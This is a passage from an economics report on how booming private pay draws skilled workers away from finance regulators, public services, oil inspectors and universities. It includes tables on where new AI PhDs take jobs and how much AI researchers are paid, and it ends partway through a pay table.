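An earlier version of the study, Marin and Vona's *Finance and the Misallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent* (2017), linked the movement of science, engineering and mathematics graduates into finance to a cumulative loss of 6.6 percent in manufacturing's labour productivity growth between 1980 and 2014. The published version omits this figure and describes the effect on innovation and productivity as an open question. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the movement. If finance had kept its 1980 share, other employers would have had only about 3 percent more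 of these graduates' time in 2019. To cause a 6.6 percent loss in manufacturing, the people who left would have had to be far more valuable than those who stayed.

### Did finance get the ablest people?

The finance boom may not have drawn the most talented people away from other fields. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2023) matched the records of Swedish workers to their scores on military aptitude tests, which they took before choosing a career. Finance pay rose sharply relative to pay elsewhere, but the ability of people in finance did not rise, either on average or at the top. Pay also rose for finance workers at different levels of ability and education. This suggests that financial firms were sharing unusually large profits with their staff rather than bidding for rare talent. An earlier version of the paper (2018) concluded that the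 findings "alleviate concerns about a brain drain."

This is the best measure of ability in any of these studies, but the conclusion goes a little further than the finding. An industry can drain talent from others without changing the average ability of its own staff. Suppose one in ten people is exceptional in an economy with 100 people in finance and 900 elsewhere. If finance doubles in size by hiring people of the same average ability, its exceptional staff go from 10 to 20 and other employers' fall from 90 to 80, but the average test score in finance doesn't change. Ruling out a drain therefore requires headcounts as well as averages. General ability tests may also miss the skills that matter most to an engineering firm. If finance hired ten engineers in place of ten lawyers with the same scores, its average would stay the same while engineering lost ten people.

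Just before the 2008 recession, almost a third of the engineering majors entering the workforce from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had jobs lined up in finance, according to the Daily Herald. Shu, in *Are the "best and brightest" going into finance?*, followed people who earned bachelor's degrees at MIT between 1994 and 2012. Among science and engineering graduates, those with higher grades later obtained more patents, even when Shu compared people with the same major and type of career. They were also less likely to take a first job in finance. The graduates who went to Wall Street were therefore, on average, not the ones most likely to become inventors.

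This fits the version of Roy's model in which the skills that two employers want are only loosely related, so people who are unusually good at science tend to stay in it. But a student who already plans to become a banker has less reason to work hard at thermodynamics. The lower grades may therefore partly reflect finance's appeal, and some of these people might have made good inventors if the banks had not been hiring. Even a below-average MIT graduate is a very able engineer by national standards, so a study that compares MIT graduates only with each other cannot measure how much the country loses when hundreds of them go into finance.

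French engineers seem to have behaved differently. Marin and Vona describe work by Celerier and Vallee, who measured engineers' ability by how selective their schools were. The share of graduates of top French engineering schools who worked in finance rose from 2 percent in 1986 to 8 percent in 2011, and finance paid an especially large premium to graduates of the best schools. The contrast with Sweden may partly reflect who was sampled. The superstar effect is strong for people who manage huge funds but not for branch managers, and a study of a whole country's finance workers includes far more branch managers. However, the Swedish study found no rise at the top of the distribution either, so the two countries may really have differed. Stockholm is also a much smaller financial centre than London or New York, where many French engineers could go.

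Marin and Vona's pay figures are consistent with both explanations. Technical graduates in technical jobs earned about 30 percent more in finance than in similar jobs elsewhere, after allowing for age, education and other traits. Other research suggests that up to half of such differences may come from abler people choosing better-paid paths, but halving the estimate still leaves a premium of about 14 percent. The premium was roughly the same for low and high earners in technical jobs, which looks more like a reward for a skill than for exceptional talent. Among technical graduates who became managers or financial specialists, it was much larger for the highest earners.

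The studies all find that finance attracted more technical graduates, but their findings differ on whether these were the best ones. The estimates of harm are the weakest part of this research, ranging from no loss to a large one. The larger estimates imply that a few percent of skilled workers made an enormous difference. That could be true if the people who left were exceptional, but the Swedish and MIT data suggest that most were not.

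### After the bust

When a boom ends, people may move to another industry rather than return to public work. *The reallocation of talent in the American economy* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) quotes New York Times figures on the first jobs of MIT graduates before and after the 2008 financial crash. Finance took 31 percent of graduates in 2006 and 9.9 percent in 2013, while software companies went from 10.5 to 28.1 percent. The two industries' combined share fell only from 41.5 to 38 percent, so all other destinations together, including universities and government, gained less than 4 percentage points.

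The shares do not prove that students who would have gone into banking became programmers instead. Shu (2014), an earlier version of the MIT study, treated the 2008 crisis as a natural experiment because it suddenly removed many entry-level finance jobs. Most of these jobs were in less mathematical work such as investment banking. The students who lost out were mainly management and economics majors without a second major in science or engineering, so hiring them would have done little to help a laboratory short of engineers.

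Across the country, technical graduates kept moving into finance after the crash. Their share of hours worked in the industry rose from about 6.4 percent in 2009 to 8.9 percent in 2019, nearly half of the increase since 1980. About two-thirds of that rise came from a shift towards jobs that employ many technical graduates, such as programming. Technical graduates were most likely to work in finance between the ages of 35 and 45, so figures on first jobs miss many who move.

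People who enter an industry during a boom may also stay because of how their careers began. Kneer cites research by Oyer on Stanford business graduates, which concluded that people become investment bankers largely because of circumstances rather than innate suitability. New bankers earned about 64 percent more than classmates who went into consulting, and the gap grew with time. Someone who joined a bank because the market was strong that year would soon have to give up a lot of pay to leave.

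Universities did better at attracting researchers after the internet bust of 2000–2001, though mainly new ones. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends from the 2007-2008 CRA Taulbee Survey* counted 1,877 new PhDs in 2007–08, more than twice as many as in 1996–97. Bachelor's degrees in computer science fell by 10 percent in the same year, after falling nearly 20 percent the year before. The most likely explanation is that students who started doctorates when technology jobs were scarce were finishing six or seven years later, while undergraduate graduating classes were smaller because students had avoided the subject after the crash. A bust can therefore give universities more young researchers to hire for a while, and fewer later.

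People who return to public work many years after a boom may also have outdated skills. Marin and Vona cite research by Deming and Noray, which found that science and engineering graduates in technical jobs have a pay advantage early on, but that their pay later levels off because their skills go out of date, especially in jobs that depend heavily on new technology. A university or government agency might therefore find it easier to match older technical workers' salaries, but those workers would need to update some of their knowledge.

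## Regulators and public services when private pay rises

Economists can study hospitals and schools to see what happens to a public service when its staff could earn more elsewhere. Studies of the finance boom cannot show this because they follow engineers from one industry to another. Governments often set pay in hospitals and schools, so it responds slowly when private pay rises, and economists can measure some of the services' results, such as deaths and test scores.

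### Fixed pay in hospitals and schools

England's National Health Service pays nurses almost the same salary everywhere, although other employers pay much more in some areas than in others. Nurses in high-wage areas therefore give up more pay by staying. In *Can Pay Regulation Kill?*, Propper and Van Reenen (2010) tested whether hospitals did worse where outside pay was higher, using deaths among emergency heart-attack patients as the measure. These patients suit the test because ambulances usually take them to a nearby hospital, whatever its reputation. The data covered hospitals across England over several years, so the comparison did not have to rely on a single year's differences between rich and poor areas.

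A 10 percent rise in the outside wage was associated with a 7 percent rise in the death rate. At a hospital where 100 in every 1,000 of these patients die, that would mean seven more deaths. Propper and Van Reenen found that regulated pay raised the death rate nationally. Uniform pay should help hospitals in low-wage areas, where a nurse's salary compares well with other jobs, but any lives saved there did not make up for those lost elsewhere.

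In an earlier working paper with the same title, Hall, Propper and Van Reenen estimated the rise in deaths at 4 to 8 percent and attributed much of it to temporary staff. Hospitals that could not offer higher wages relied more on agency nurses. The number of nurses on the wards could therefore have looked normal while care got worse.

Prosperous areas might have worse services for some other reason. To check, Hall and colleagues looked at 42 other service sectors where employers could set their own pay, including nursing homes, and found no systematic link between outside wages and performance. This makes fixed pay a much more likely cause, though the check would not detect a change in the patients, such as more severe heart attacks in a booming area.

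*Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2020) compared Florida teachers who began their careers in recessions with those who began in better times. Recessions provide a natural experiment because they worsen people's other job options regardless of how well those people would teach. The study measured the value added of 33,000 public-school teachers, which is how much better or worse a teacher's pupils do in tests than their earlier results would predict.

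Teachers who started in recessions raised test scores significantly more than other teachers. Differences in who later quit did not explain the result, and it held in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Nagler and colleagues interpret the result with Roy's model, suggesting that people who would teach well also tend to have good alternatives, and that more of them choose teaching when those alternatives disappear.

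Teachers hired during recessions were better, but neither their observed characteristics nor the classes they taught explained the difference, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. A school system that tracked only qualifications would therefore have missed it. Many of these teachers stayed after the economy recovered. If weaker teachers hired during a boom also stay, the boom could affect pupils for decades.

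The result concerns people choosing a career, so it supports raising starting pay more strongly than raising all teachers' pay. The Fordham Institute noted of a 2015 version of the paper that higher wages for existing teachers would not necessarily improve their performance. Evidence from ordinary recessions also cannot show how far teacher quality would fall if private employers offered several times a teacher's salary.

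### Oil inspectors during the drilling boom

The US Department of the Interior leases federal land and seabed to oil companies and inspects their wells. It competes with those companies for petroleum engineers, geologists and inspectors. In the decade before 2014, high oil prices and new ways of drilling in shale and deep water gave the department more to inspect and its staff better job options elsewhere.

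The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. These average salaries, in thousands of 2012 dollars, come from GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014).

| Occupation | Government, 2002 | Industry, 2002 | Government, 2012 | Industry, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum engineers | 93 | 123 | 97 | 161 |
| Geologists | 96 | 127 | 97 | 150 |
| Natural resource specialists | 91 | 77 | 79 | 79 |

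Industry paid petroleum engineers 33 percent more than the government did in 2002 and 66 percent more in 2012. The gap was wider where companies were drilling most. In North Dakota, officials said new engineers in industry earned at least twice as much as the government's mid-level engineers. Natural resource specialists, many of them biologists, had no pay gap because oil companies had less use for their skills. The figures leave out benefits such as pensions and holidays.

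The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on land, lost 21.7 percent of its petroleum engineers in the 2012 fiscal year, compared with an average of 9.1 percent for all federal jobs. Nearly half of the engineers who left had resigned, and about a third had retired. The bureau's total fell from 79 petroleum engineers in 2010 to 69 in 2012. Over that period, the five offices that received the most applications to drill lost 21.2 percent of their engineers a year, while the other offices lost 11.4 percent. This comparison is useful because all the offices had the same employer, but the extra work at the busy offices may also have driven people out.

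Offshore, the number of petroleum engineers rose from about 153 to 178 over the same two years. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspects offshore rigs, lost less than 7 percent of its petroleum engineers in 2012, although companies in the Gulf of Mexico were raising salaries and signing bonuses. Working conditions may be part of the reason. Many industry jobs involve up to two weeks at a time offshore, while the bureau's engineers and inspectors rarely spend more than five nights there. One manager told GAO that some recruits had left industry because they did not want to be away from their families so long.

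GAO also surveyed the managers of 44 field offices, 40 of whom replied. They reported almost 200 vacancies in 2012, and nearly 90 percent of these took more than three months to fill. There were 66 vacancies for petroleum engineers in a workforce with 177 such posts. Low pay and slow hiring were both obstacles. The offshore bureaus took an average of 197 days to hire a petroleum engineer, against a government target of 80, and officials said that applicants had often found other work by the time anyone contacted them.

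Vacancies reduced oversight. Of the 20 offices that were short of inspectors, 13 reported carrying out fewer inspections than they would have with a full staff, and 9 reported making their inspections less thorough. Some offices borrowed staff, including North Dakota's, which got help from Montana, where work then fell behind. These answers came from managers who had an interest in getting more staff, but they are fairly good evidence that the regulator did less. They do not measure the resulting harm to the public, such as spills or injuries.

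### What staffing had to do with Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reported that the Interior Department was having trouble hiring, training and keeping the experts it needed. GAO repeated this finding to Congress in *Oil and Gas Management* after the accident.

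Two inquiries within the department then examined its staffing, and GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) summarises their findings. The department's Inspector General found that engineers in the Gulf were working extra hours because of staff shortages and could not attend training. The Inspector General warned that if the shortages continued, engineers might burn out and review companies' plans less thoroughly, and also blamed hiring problems in the Pacific region on the oil industry's much higher pay. A safety board appointed by the Interior Secretary found no formal training programme for offshore inspectors, and almost half of those it surveyed said their training was insufficient.

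An overworked and poorly trained regulator is less likely to catch a dangerous mistake, but none of the inquiries' staffing findings attributes the explosion to a lack of staff or identifies a check that would have prevented it and that nobody was available to make. Pay did not cause every weakness, either. The Bureau of Land Management also had to compete with oil companies for staff, yet it already had a programme to train, test and certify its inspectors. The lack of such a programme offshore was probably a failure of management as well as money.

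### The pay rise and the oil slump

In February 2011, the Interior Department asked for higher pay for its engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf. The government's personnel office declined because of a federal pay freeze. Congress then granted a 25 percent rise in basic pay, which took effect in April 2012. Staff gained less than 25 percent because the new rate did not include the usual allowance for expensive areas. At one Texas office, that allowance was already worth more than the rise, so staff there got no increase.

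Interior could also pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, but it rarely did so at first. The Bureau of Land Management gave its petroleum engineers no retention bonuses in 2011 and three in 2012. Officials blamed tight budgets, though the department as a whole spent about $1 million less on recruitment, relocation and retention bonuses in 2011 than the rules allowed. According to GAO, the number of staff receiving retention bonuses at the land bureau and the offshore safety bureau then rose from 14 in 2012 to 346 in 2014.

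In 2015 and 2016, the personnel office approved pay rises of up to 35 percent in 11 states. A 35 percent rise would have brought a petroleum engineer on the average federal salary of 2012 to about $131,000. That is still $30,000 below the industry average, about the same gap as in 2002.

Oil prices began to fall in mid-2014, and the boom was over by the time the personnel office approved the last of the pay rises in March 2016. Officials said that higher pay and the industry's downturn had both probably helped them fill vacancies. The bureau that leases offshore tracts reported in May 2015 that it was fully staffed, although its Gulf office had some vacancies again a few months later. Because pay rose and competition for staff fell at about the same time, the hiring record alone cannot show which mattered more. The Interior Department had not yet evaluated the rises by September 2016.

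GAO tried to separate the two by analysing about 29,000 people who entered these occupations across the federal government between 2003 and 2014. Each extra $1,000 of salary was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of leaving. If that held for large increases, a $20,000 raise would cut the odds by about a third. People were also more likely to leave when energy companies' share prices were rising quickly. But better-paid staff may differ from others in ways the model did not capture. Those who accepted retention bonuses also had to promise to stay for a set period, which would reduce departures even if the money itself did not persuade them to stay.

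Pay alone does not explain some of the results. Natural resource specialists were more likely to leave than inspectors, although industry paid them no more than the government did. Officials had earlier told GAO that some of these specialists moved to other federal agencies where they could make more use of their training in fields such as biology.

The slump gave Interior a chance to hire people who might have gone to oil companies in better years, but Interior then had to keep them. The Bureau of Land Management took 12 to 18 months to recruit, train and certify an entry-level engineer or inspector, and in April 2016 it expected companies to start competing for such staff again within about the same time. According to GAO, Interior later reported a net gain in key oil and gas staff over the 2016 to 2018 fiscal years. Oil prices partly recovered over that period, so the gain is mildly encouraging,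 though a headcount does not measure how able the staff were.

A government can evidently lose experts through its own decisions as well as through a boom. After the Bureau of Land Management announced in 2019 that its headquarters would move to Grand Junction, Colorado, so many headquarters staff left that vacancies rose by about 169 percent, according to GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025).

### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

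Engineers at the Interior Department often left for the companies they had regulated, and the same happens in finance. Many people fear that regulators will go easy on a company they hope to join. Sheila Bair, who led the US agency that insures bank deposits, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated, PBS reported.

Former regulators can also use their knowledge and contacts against the agency they left. In *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported that former employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, routinely helped companies influence new rules, contest investigations and win exemptions from the law. A one-year ban stops former senior officials from appearing before the SEC for a client, but they can still advise colleagues behind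 the scenes.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, looked for signs of leniency before people left. They followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, a period that included the agency's 2002 pay reform. Roughly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times. A lawyer who wants such a job could go easy on the firm's clients to win favour, or could fight hard to show what they can do.

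In an early version of the study, the SEC recovered more of the losses as damages when its lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the agency, as IR Magazine reported in *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties*. In those cases, the SEC was also more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant, and criminal proceedings were more likely. The published article also concluded that the evidence mostly favoured hard work over leniency, although it found some signs of leniency.

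Law firms may hire the best litigators, who would have won heavy penalties anyway. If so, the results do not show that the hope of a private job made anyone work harder. The SEC would be losing some of its most effective lawyers, which would hurt the agency even if none of them favoured a future employer.

The study also cannot detect favours that kept a case out of court. JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think* points out that much of the SEC's work comes before litigation and is less public. An investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped would therefore not be in the data. POGO similarly argued in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that subtle effects may be hard to study statistically. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

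The largest study of bank regulators, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), used more than 35,000 careers gathered from CVs on a professional networking site. Cochrane (2014), an economist who discussed the study, noted that about 10 percent of the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, and that this flow had doubled since the financial crisis. The study found that more regulators left for private jobs during booms, and that the better educated left sooner. This partly supports Bond and Glode's prediction that booms draw away the most able regulators, though education is only a rough measure of ability.

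Regulators also seem to have more trouble keeping new staff than they used to. Of the people who started in 1988, 88 percent were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The real decline may be smaller. Someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 may have left it off a CV posted online decades later, which would inflate the 1988 figure.

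Lucca and colleagues also compared these moves with how actively regulators were punishing banks. When enforcement was intense, more people both joined and left regulators, though fewer left than joined. This is hard to explain if banks were rewarding regulators for leniency. They prefer the explanation of "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules at a regulator and banks later pay for that knowledge. This would create its own risk, because people who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are complicated. Figures on staff movements also cannot show what an individual examiner chose to overlook.

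### More able recruits, shorter stays

The prospect of a later industry job works like deferred pay. Suppose an able lawyer could earn 150 a year in industry for 20 years, or 3,000 in total. A regulator pays 100 a year and asks recruits to stay five years, but the experience raises their later industry pay to 170. Five years at 100 and fifteen at 170 add up to 3,050, so the lawyer earns slightly more by joining the regulator first. If the law banned later industry jobs, 20 years at the regulator would pay only 2,000. The regulator would then attract mainly people with worse alternatives or a strong attachment to public work.

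However, the able lawyer leaves after five years. If new staff need two years of training before they are useful, only 60 of every 100 such lawyers are useful at any one time, compared with 90 of every 100 less able people who stay for 20 years. For the regulator to gain from hiring the able recruits, they must be more than 1.5 times as productive once trained.

A boom makes this harder. Suppose industry pay doubles, to 300 for people without regulatory experience and 340 for people with it. Going straight into industry now pays 6,000 over 20 years, while spending the first five at the regulator pays 5,600, so the lawyer turns the regulator down. A three-year term would pay 6,080 over the same period, so the lawyer would still accept it. But with three-year terms, only a third of the staff would be past their training, and that third would have to be 2.7 times as productive as career staff.

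Even this overstates the value of short stays, because it ignores the time experienced staff spend training new ones. Interior's managers told GAO that training newcomers took experienced staff away from their own oversight work, and that departures left fewer people to do the training. But a regulator of a fast-changing technology, such as an AI oversight body, may value recent industry knowledge more than long service.

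## Where new AI PhDs take jobs

Graduates who go straight from a PhD to a company aren't counted as departures from a university, so their first jobs have to be tracked separately. Most of the figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974. Computing departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs report how many people graduated, in which specialty, and where they went to work. The graduates aren't surveyed, so the data include only what departments know about their former students.

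Fewer departments reply to the Taulbee Survey than in the past. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) received replies from 157 of 314 departments, or 50 percent, compared with 83 percent twenty years earlier. The response rate rose to 62 percent in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, but only because the association invited 88 fewer departments. The number that replied fell again, to 141.

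### Industry's share since 2010

The table shows how many new AI PhDs took jobs in each sector in the United States and Canada. The numbers are Taulbee Survey data from a chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute. The government column is the total minus the other two sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
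|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

In 2011, industry hired 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs and academia hired 41.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). Academia's share then fell by about half, even though universities hired slightly more new AI PhDs in 2022 than in 2010, because companies hired nearly all of the added graduates. Universities also had far more students to teach. The White House economists found that the number of AI-related bachelor's degrees more than doubled between 2010 and 2022.

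Stanford HAI gives industry's share in 2024 as both 65 percent and 62.75 percent. The higher figure counts the 288 people who went into industry out of the 442 who went into industry, academia or government. The lower one divides the same 288 by 459, because it includes 17 people whom Siek and Batten list as self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Either figure is reasonable, but only the 65 percent can be compared with the 77 percent for 2022.

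The number of new AI PhDs going to industry has stayed nearly flat since 2022, while industry's share has fallen by 12 percentage points. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 (83 percent) went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government. Stanford HAI instead states that industry's share "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia.

Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from academia. The figures are good evidence that industry's pull on new graduates did not keep growing between 2022 and 2024. But concern about a brain drain includes experienced researchers leaving universities, which a count of first jobs cannot measure. Companies also still hired twice as many new AI PhDs as universities did.

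Many of the academic jobs were temporary or junior, too. According to Siek and Batten, the 145 people who stayed in academia included 62 postdocs, 21 other researchers and 15 teachers in departments that grant PhDs. Only 38 people, or 9 percent of the 442, had tenure-track posts in such departments, the usual route to leading a research group and supervising doctoral students, though some of the postdocs will move into tenure-track posts later.

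### The rebound in 2025 and the missing answers

The move towards academia extended beyond AI. The share of all new computing PhDs taking academic jobs in North America rose from a record low of 25.8 percent in 2022 to 30.6 percent in 2023, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024). Siek and Batten put the share at 38.7 percent in 2024.

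The shift from industry to academia then reversed in 2025. The Computing Research Association now tracks 63 departments that have reported every year since 2020, so that changes in who responds don't distort the trend. Among their US graduates, industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. These figures cover all of computing, and AI may have followed a different trend in 2025. But AI had moved with the rest of computing until then, so it would be risky to treat 2024 as the start of a lasting return to universities.

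These percentages leave out everyone whose job the department did not know. In 2025, US departments that replied to the survey awarded 2,093 computing PhDs. They knew that 935 of these graduates had gone into industry and 580 had done something else, but had no information on the other 578. If none of the 578 joined a company, industry's share was

935 / 2,093 ≈ 45%

and if all of them did, it was

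(935 + 578) / 2,093 ≈ 72%

The association's figure for this larger group, 61.7 percent, is right only if the missing graduates went into industry at the same rate as the others. They may well not have, because a department can easily use online staff lists to find former students who became academics, while those who joined start-ups may be harder to trace. If 80 percent of the missing graduates went into industry, industry's true share was 67 percent.

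The trend may be real even though the 27-point range is wider than any of the yearly changes. Departments lost track of a similar proportion of graduates in 2024. If the missing graduates went to much the same places in both years, the error was about the same too, and industry's share did rise.

Departments listed 545 graduates as AI specialists in 2024. Only 48 of them had unknown jobs, which puts industry's share of this group between 57 and 65 percent. But departments gave no specialty for another 545 graduates, and three-quarters of those also had unknown jobs. AI accounted for 30 percent of graduates with a known specialty. If the same was true of the others, the AI count is missing about 165 PhDs, and industry's share of all new AI PhDs could be anywhere from roughly 46 to 70 percent.

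### What graduates report themselves

The US government asks doctoral students about their job plans shortly before they graduate, in its Survey of Earned Doctorates. More than 90 percent respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The results cover computing as a whole, and the job figures exclude postdocs and people without a definite job.

In 2022, 75.0 percent of these computing graduates were going into industry and 18.1 percent into academia, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. By 2024, the center found 63.0 percent going into industry and 30.3 percent into academia. Because these results are so similar and come from a survey with a much better response rate, the shift toward academia up to 2024 was very likely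 real.

Although the tenure-track share of academic jobs fell from about 65 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2024, tenure-track jobs rose from about 12 to 19 percent of all definite jobs. Universities therefore gained substantially, and not only in temporary posts, at least in computing generally.

Over a longer period, academia's share in this survey has fallen while the number of PhDs it hires has grown, as in Akcigit and colleagues' data. Of the computing PhDs who found jobs in the United States, 52.7 percent went into academia in 2004 and 27.6 percent in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. Those shares work out at about 206 people in 2004 and 379 in 2024. Starting from 2004 makes the fall in share look especially steep, because technology companies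 were hiring less after the internet bust. In 1994, academia's share was 41.5 percent.

The share of these graduates who took government jobs fell from 6.5 percent in 1994 to 2.5 percent in 2024, the lowest share in any of the ten broad fields of science and engineering.

| Field of PhD | Share taking government jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 2.5% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 4.4% |
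| Physical sciences | 6.5% |
| Engineering | 7.2% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 8.9% |
| Social sciences | 14.4% |
| Geosciences, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 26.1% |
| All science and engineering | 9.1% |

The number of computing PhDs going into government also fell, from about 52 in 2019 to 34 in 2024, though a change in how the agency classifies fields may explain part of the drop. Stanford HAI describes a gradual rise in the share of AI PhDs entering government, from 0.7 percent (two people) in 2021 to 2 percent (nine people) in 2024. One agency hiring a handful of graduates could change that trend.

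### More graduates now, perhaps fewer later

The number of new AI PhDs depends on the definition. White House economists found 205 US doctorates in 2022 with "artificial intelligence" as the degree field. Stanford HAI counts about 6,000 in 2024 in subjects relevant to AI software, including computational mathematics.

Between 2015 and 2022, adverts for AI software jobs grew by an average of 31.7 percent a year, while doctorates relevant to that work grew by 2.9 percent, according to White House economists. Many of the adverts were for jobs that don't need a PhD, so this comparison overstates the shortage of researchers. But it fits the prediction that the supply of researchers responds slowly to demand when training takes years.

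Growth in computer science doctorates has since picked up. Regular respondents to the Computing Research Association's survey awarded 897 in 2020 and a record 1,351 in 2025. Most of the 2025 graduates would have started before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the recent surge in AI pay cannot be why they enrolled.

The next few classes may be smaller. New enrolment in computer science doctorates fell by 15 percent in 2025, even though foreign applications had risen by 88 percent since 2022 and domestic ones by 44 percent. The drop is therefore probably due to limits on places, funding or visas. Foreign students earn 55 percent of US doctorates relevant to AI software, and Stanford HAI expects their numbers to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment.

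Universities may also have fewer people to teach students. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent in 2025 and the number of full professors fell by 5.4 percent. These declines are more direct evidence of a loss of academic staff than the first-job figures, and they came in a year when a record number of people earned PhDs. The survey doesn't show how many of these professors went to AI companies, retired, or were not replaced because of tight budgets. Departments expected to hire more assistant professors the following year.

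### What AI PhDs wanted in 2020

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of 254 people with AI PhDs from leading US universities about what they looked for in a job. The researchers worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and ran the survey between November 2019 and January 2020, long before companies began offering today's highest salaries.

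Between 64 and 70 percent of respondents called each of four things extremely important: room to grow, good colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical problems, and freedom to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same about salary. Respondents rated academia well on colleagues, technical problems and research freedom, and poorly only on pay. This helps explain why universities can still recruit when companies pay several times as much.

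Respondents rated government lowest of all the sectors on growth, colleagues and research freedom, so higher salaries alone would not have made it competitive. Only 31 percent would consider a government job, compared with 75 percent for academia and 68 percent for a large company. Limited recruiting may also have been part of the problem. Most respondents had heard from a recruiter for a company or a university, but fewer than one in five had heard from one for a government agency. Aiken and colleagues could not tell whether more recruiting would have changed anyone's mind.

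The survey probably overstates the share of AI PhDs who worked in academia. Only 11 percent of those contacted responded, and 54 percent of the respondents worked in academia. An earlier CSET study of CVs from a similar group found 34 percent in academia and 60 percent in companies. Pay may matter more to foreign graduates, who now earn most of these degrees. Among foreign respondents working in the United States, 61 percent named salary as a main reason for choosing their first job after the PhD, compared with 41 percent of US citizens.

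Access to computing power and data was among the least important considerations in 2020, but that result is probably out of date. A researcher who wants to train or study the largest models now has much more reason to care about such access.

### What a first job leaves out

The Taulbee figures count new PhDs by their first job, so a postdoc who joins a company after two years is still counted as academic, as is a professor who later leaves. Some academics also hold joint appointments, described in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), which let them do research for a company while they continue teaching. Some professors told Fortune that these appointments were as common as ever, while one at New York University thought they had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

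The counts also don't measure graduates' ability. If AI companies had turned down most of the 66 additional people who went into academia in 2024, universities gained staff but could still have lost the strongest graduates.

It is hard to tell how many new AI PhDs preferred academia. Companies hired about the same number of them in 2024 as in 2022, although there were more graduates. The companies may have filled all their posts, or more graduates may have turned them down. In the Survey of Earned Doctorates for 2024, 22 percent of computing PhDs were still looking for a job or further study as they finished, so not everyone had a choice of offers. Asking graduates which offers they rejected, as Stern did with biologists, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

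## Career and pay records of AI researchers

Two groups of economists have followed researchers beyond their first jobs by linking their publications to employment records. Akcigit and colleagues used payroll data that US employers file for unemployment insurance, which show earnings but end in 2021. Miserocchi and colleagues used CVs from an online professional network, which lack pay data but cover 150,000 computer scientists worldwide and run to 2023.

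### How to find a researcher in payroll records

A published paper gives the author's name and university but no date of birth or home address, so it is hard to tell which of several people with the same name wrote it. Suppose Wei Chen, at a university in Pittsburgh, published a paper in 2012. Akcigit and colleagues would search government files for every Wei Chen living within about 50 miles, find the university in the Census Bureau's register of employers, and keep the Wei Chen who was on the university's payroll within two years of the paper.

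The matching worked for 63 percent of the author-paper pairs. This rate hardly changed over the two decades, so it probably doesn't explain the trends. The method misses people who live far from the institution named on their papers, and some PhD students whose stipends don't count as wages.

Anyone who had published mainly in AI, or in a related field such as data science or mathematical optimisation, counted as an AI researcher from their first paper onward. A student who wrote two papers in 2005 and then spent fifteen years programming for a bank would count as an AI researcher in industry. By this definition, industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. Companies keep some results secret, but part of the difference probably comes from counting people who no longer do research.

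### The pay gap at the top and at the average

The table gives annual pay from Akcigit and colleagues' data, in thousands of 2015 dollars. The "top 1%" and "top 10%" figures are the salaries that only 1% and 10% of researchers exceed. The averages are geometric means, which are less affected by very high salaries than ordinary averages are.

| AI researchers | Years | Industry | Academia | Industry pay ÷ academic pay |
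|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2001 | 595 | 301 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 2021 | 1,940 | 392 | 4.9 |
| Top 10% | 2001 | 236 | 184 | 1.3 |
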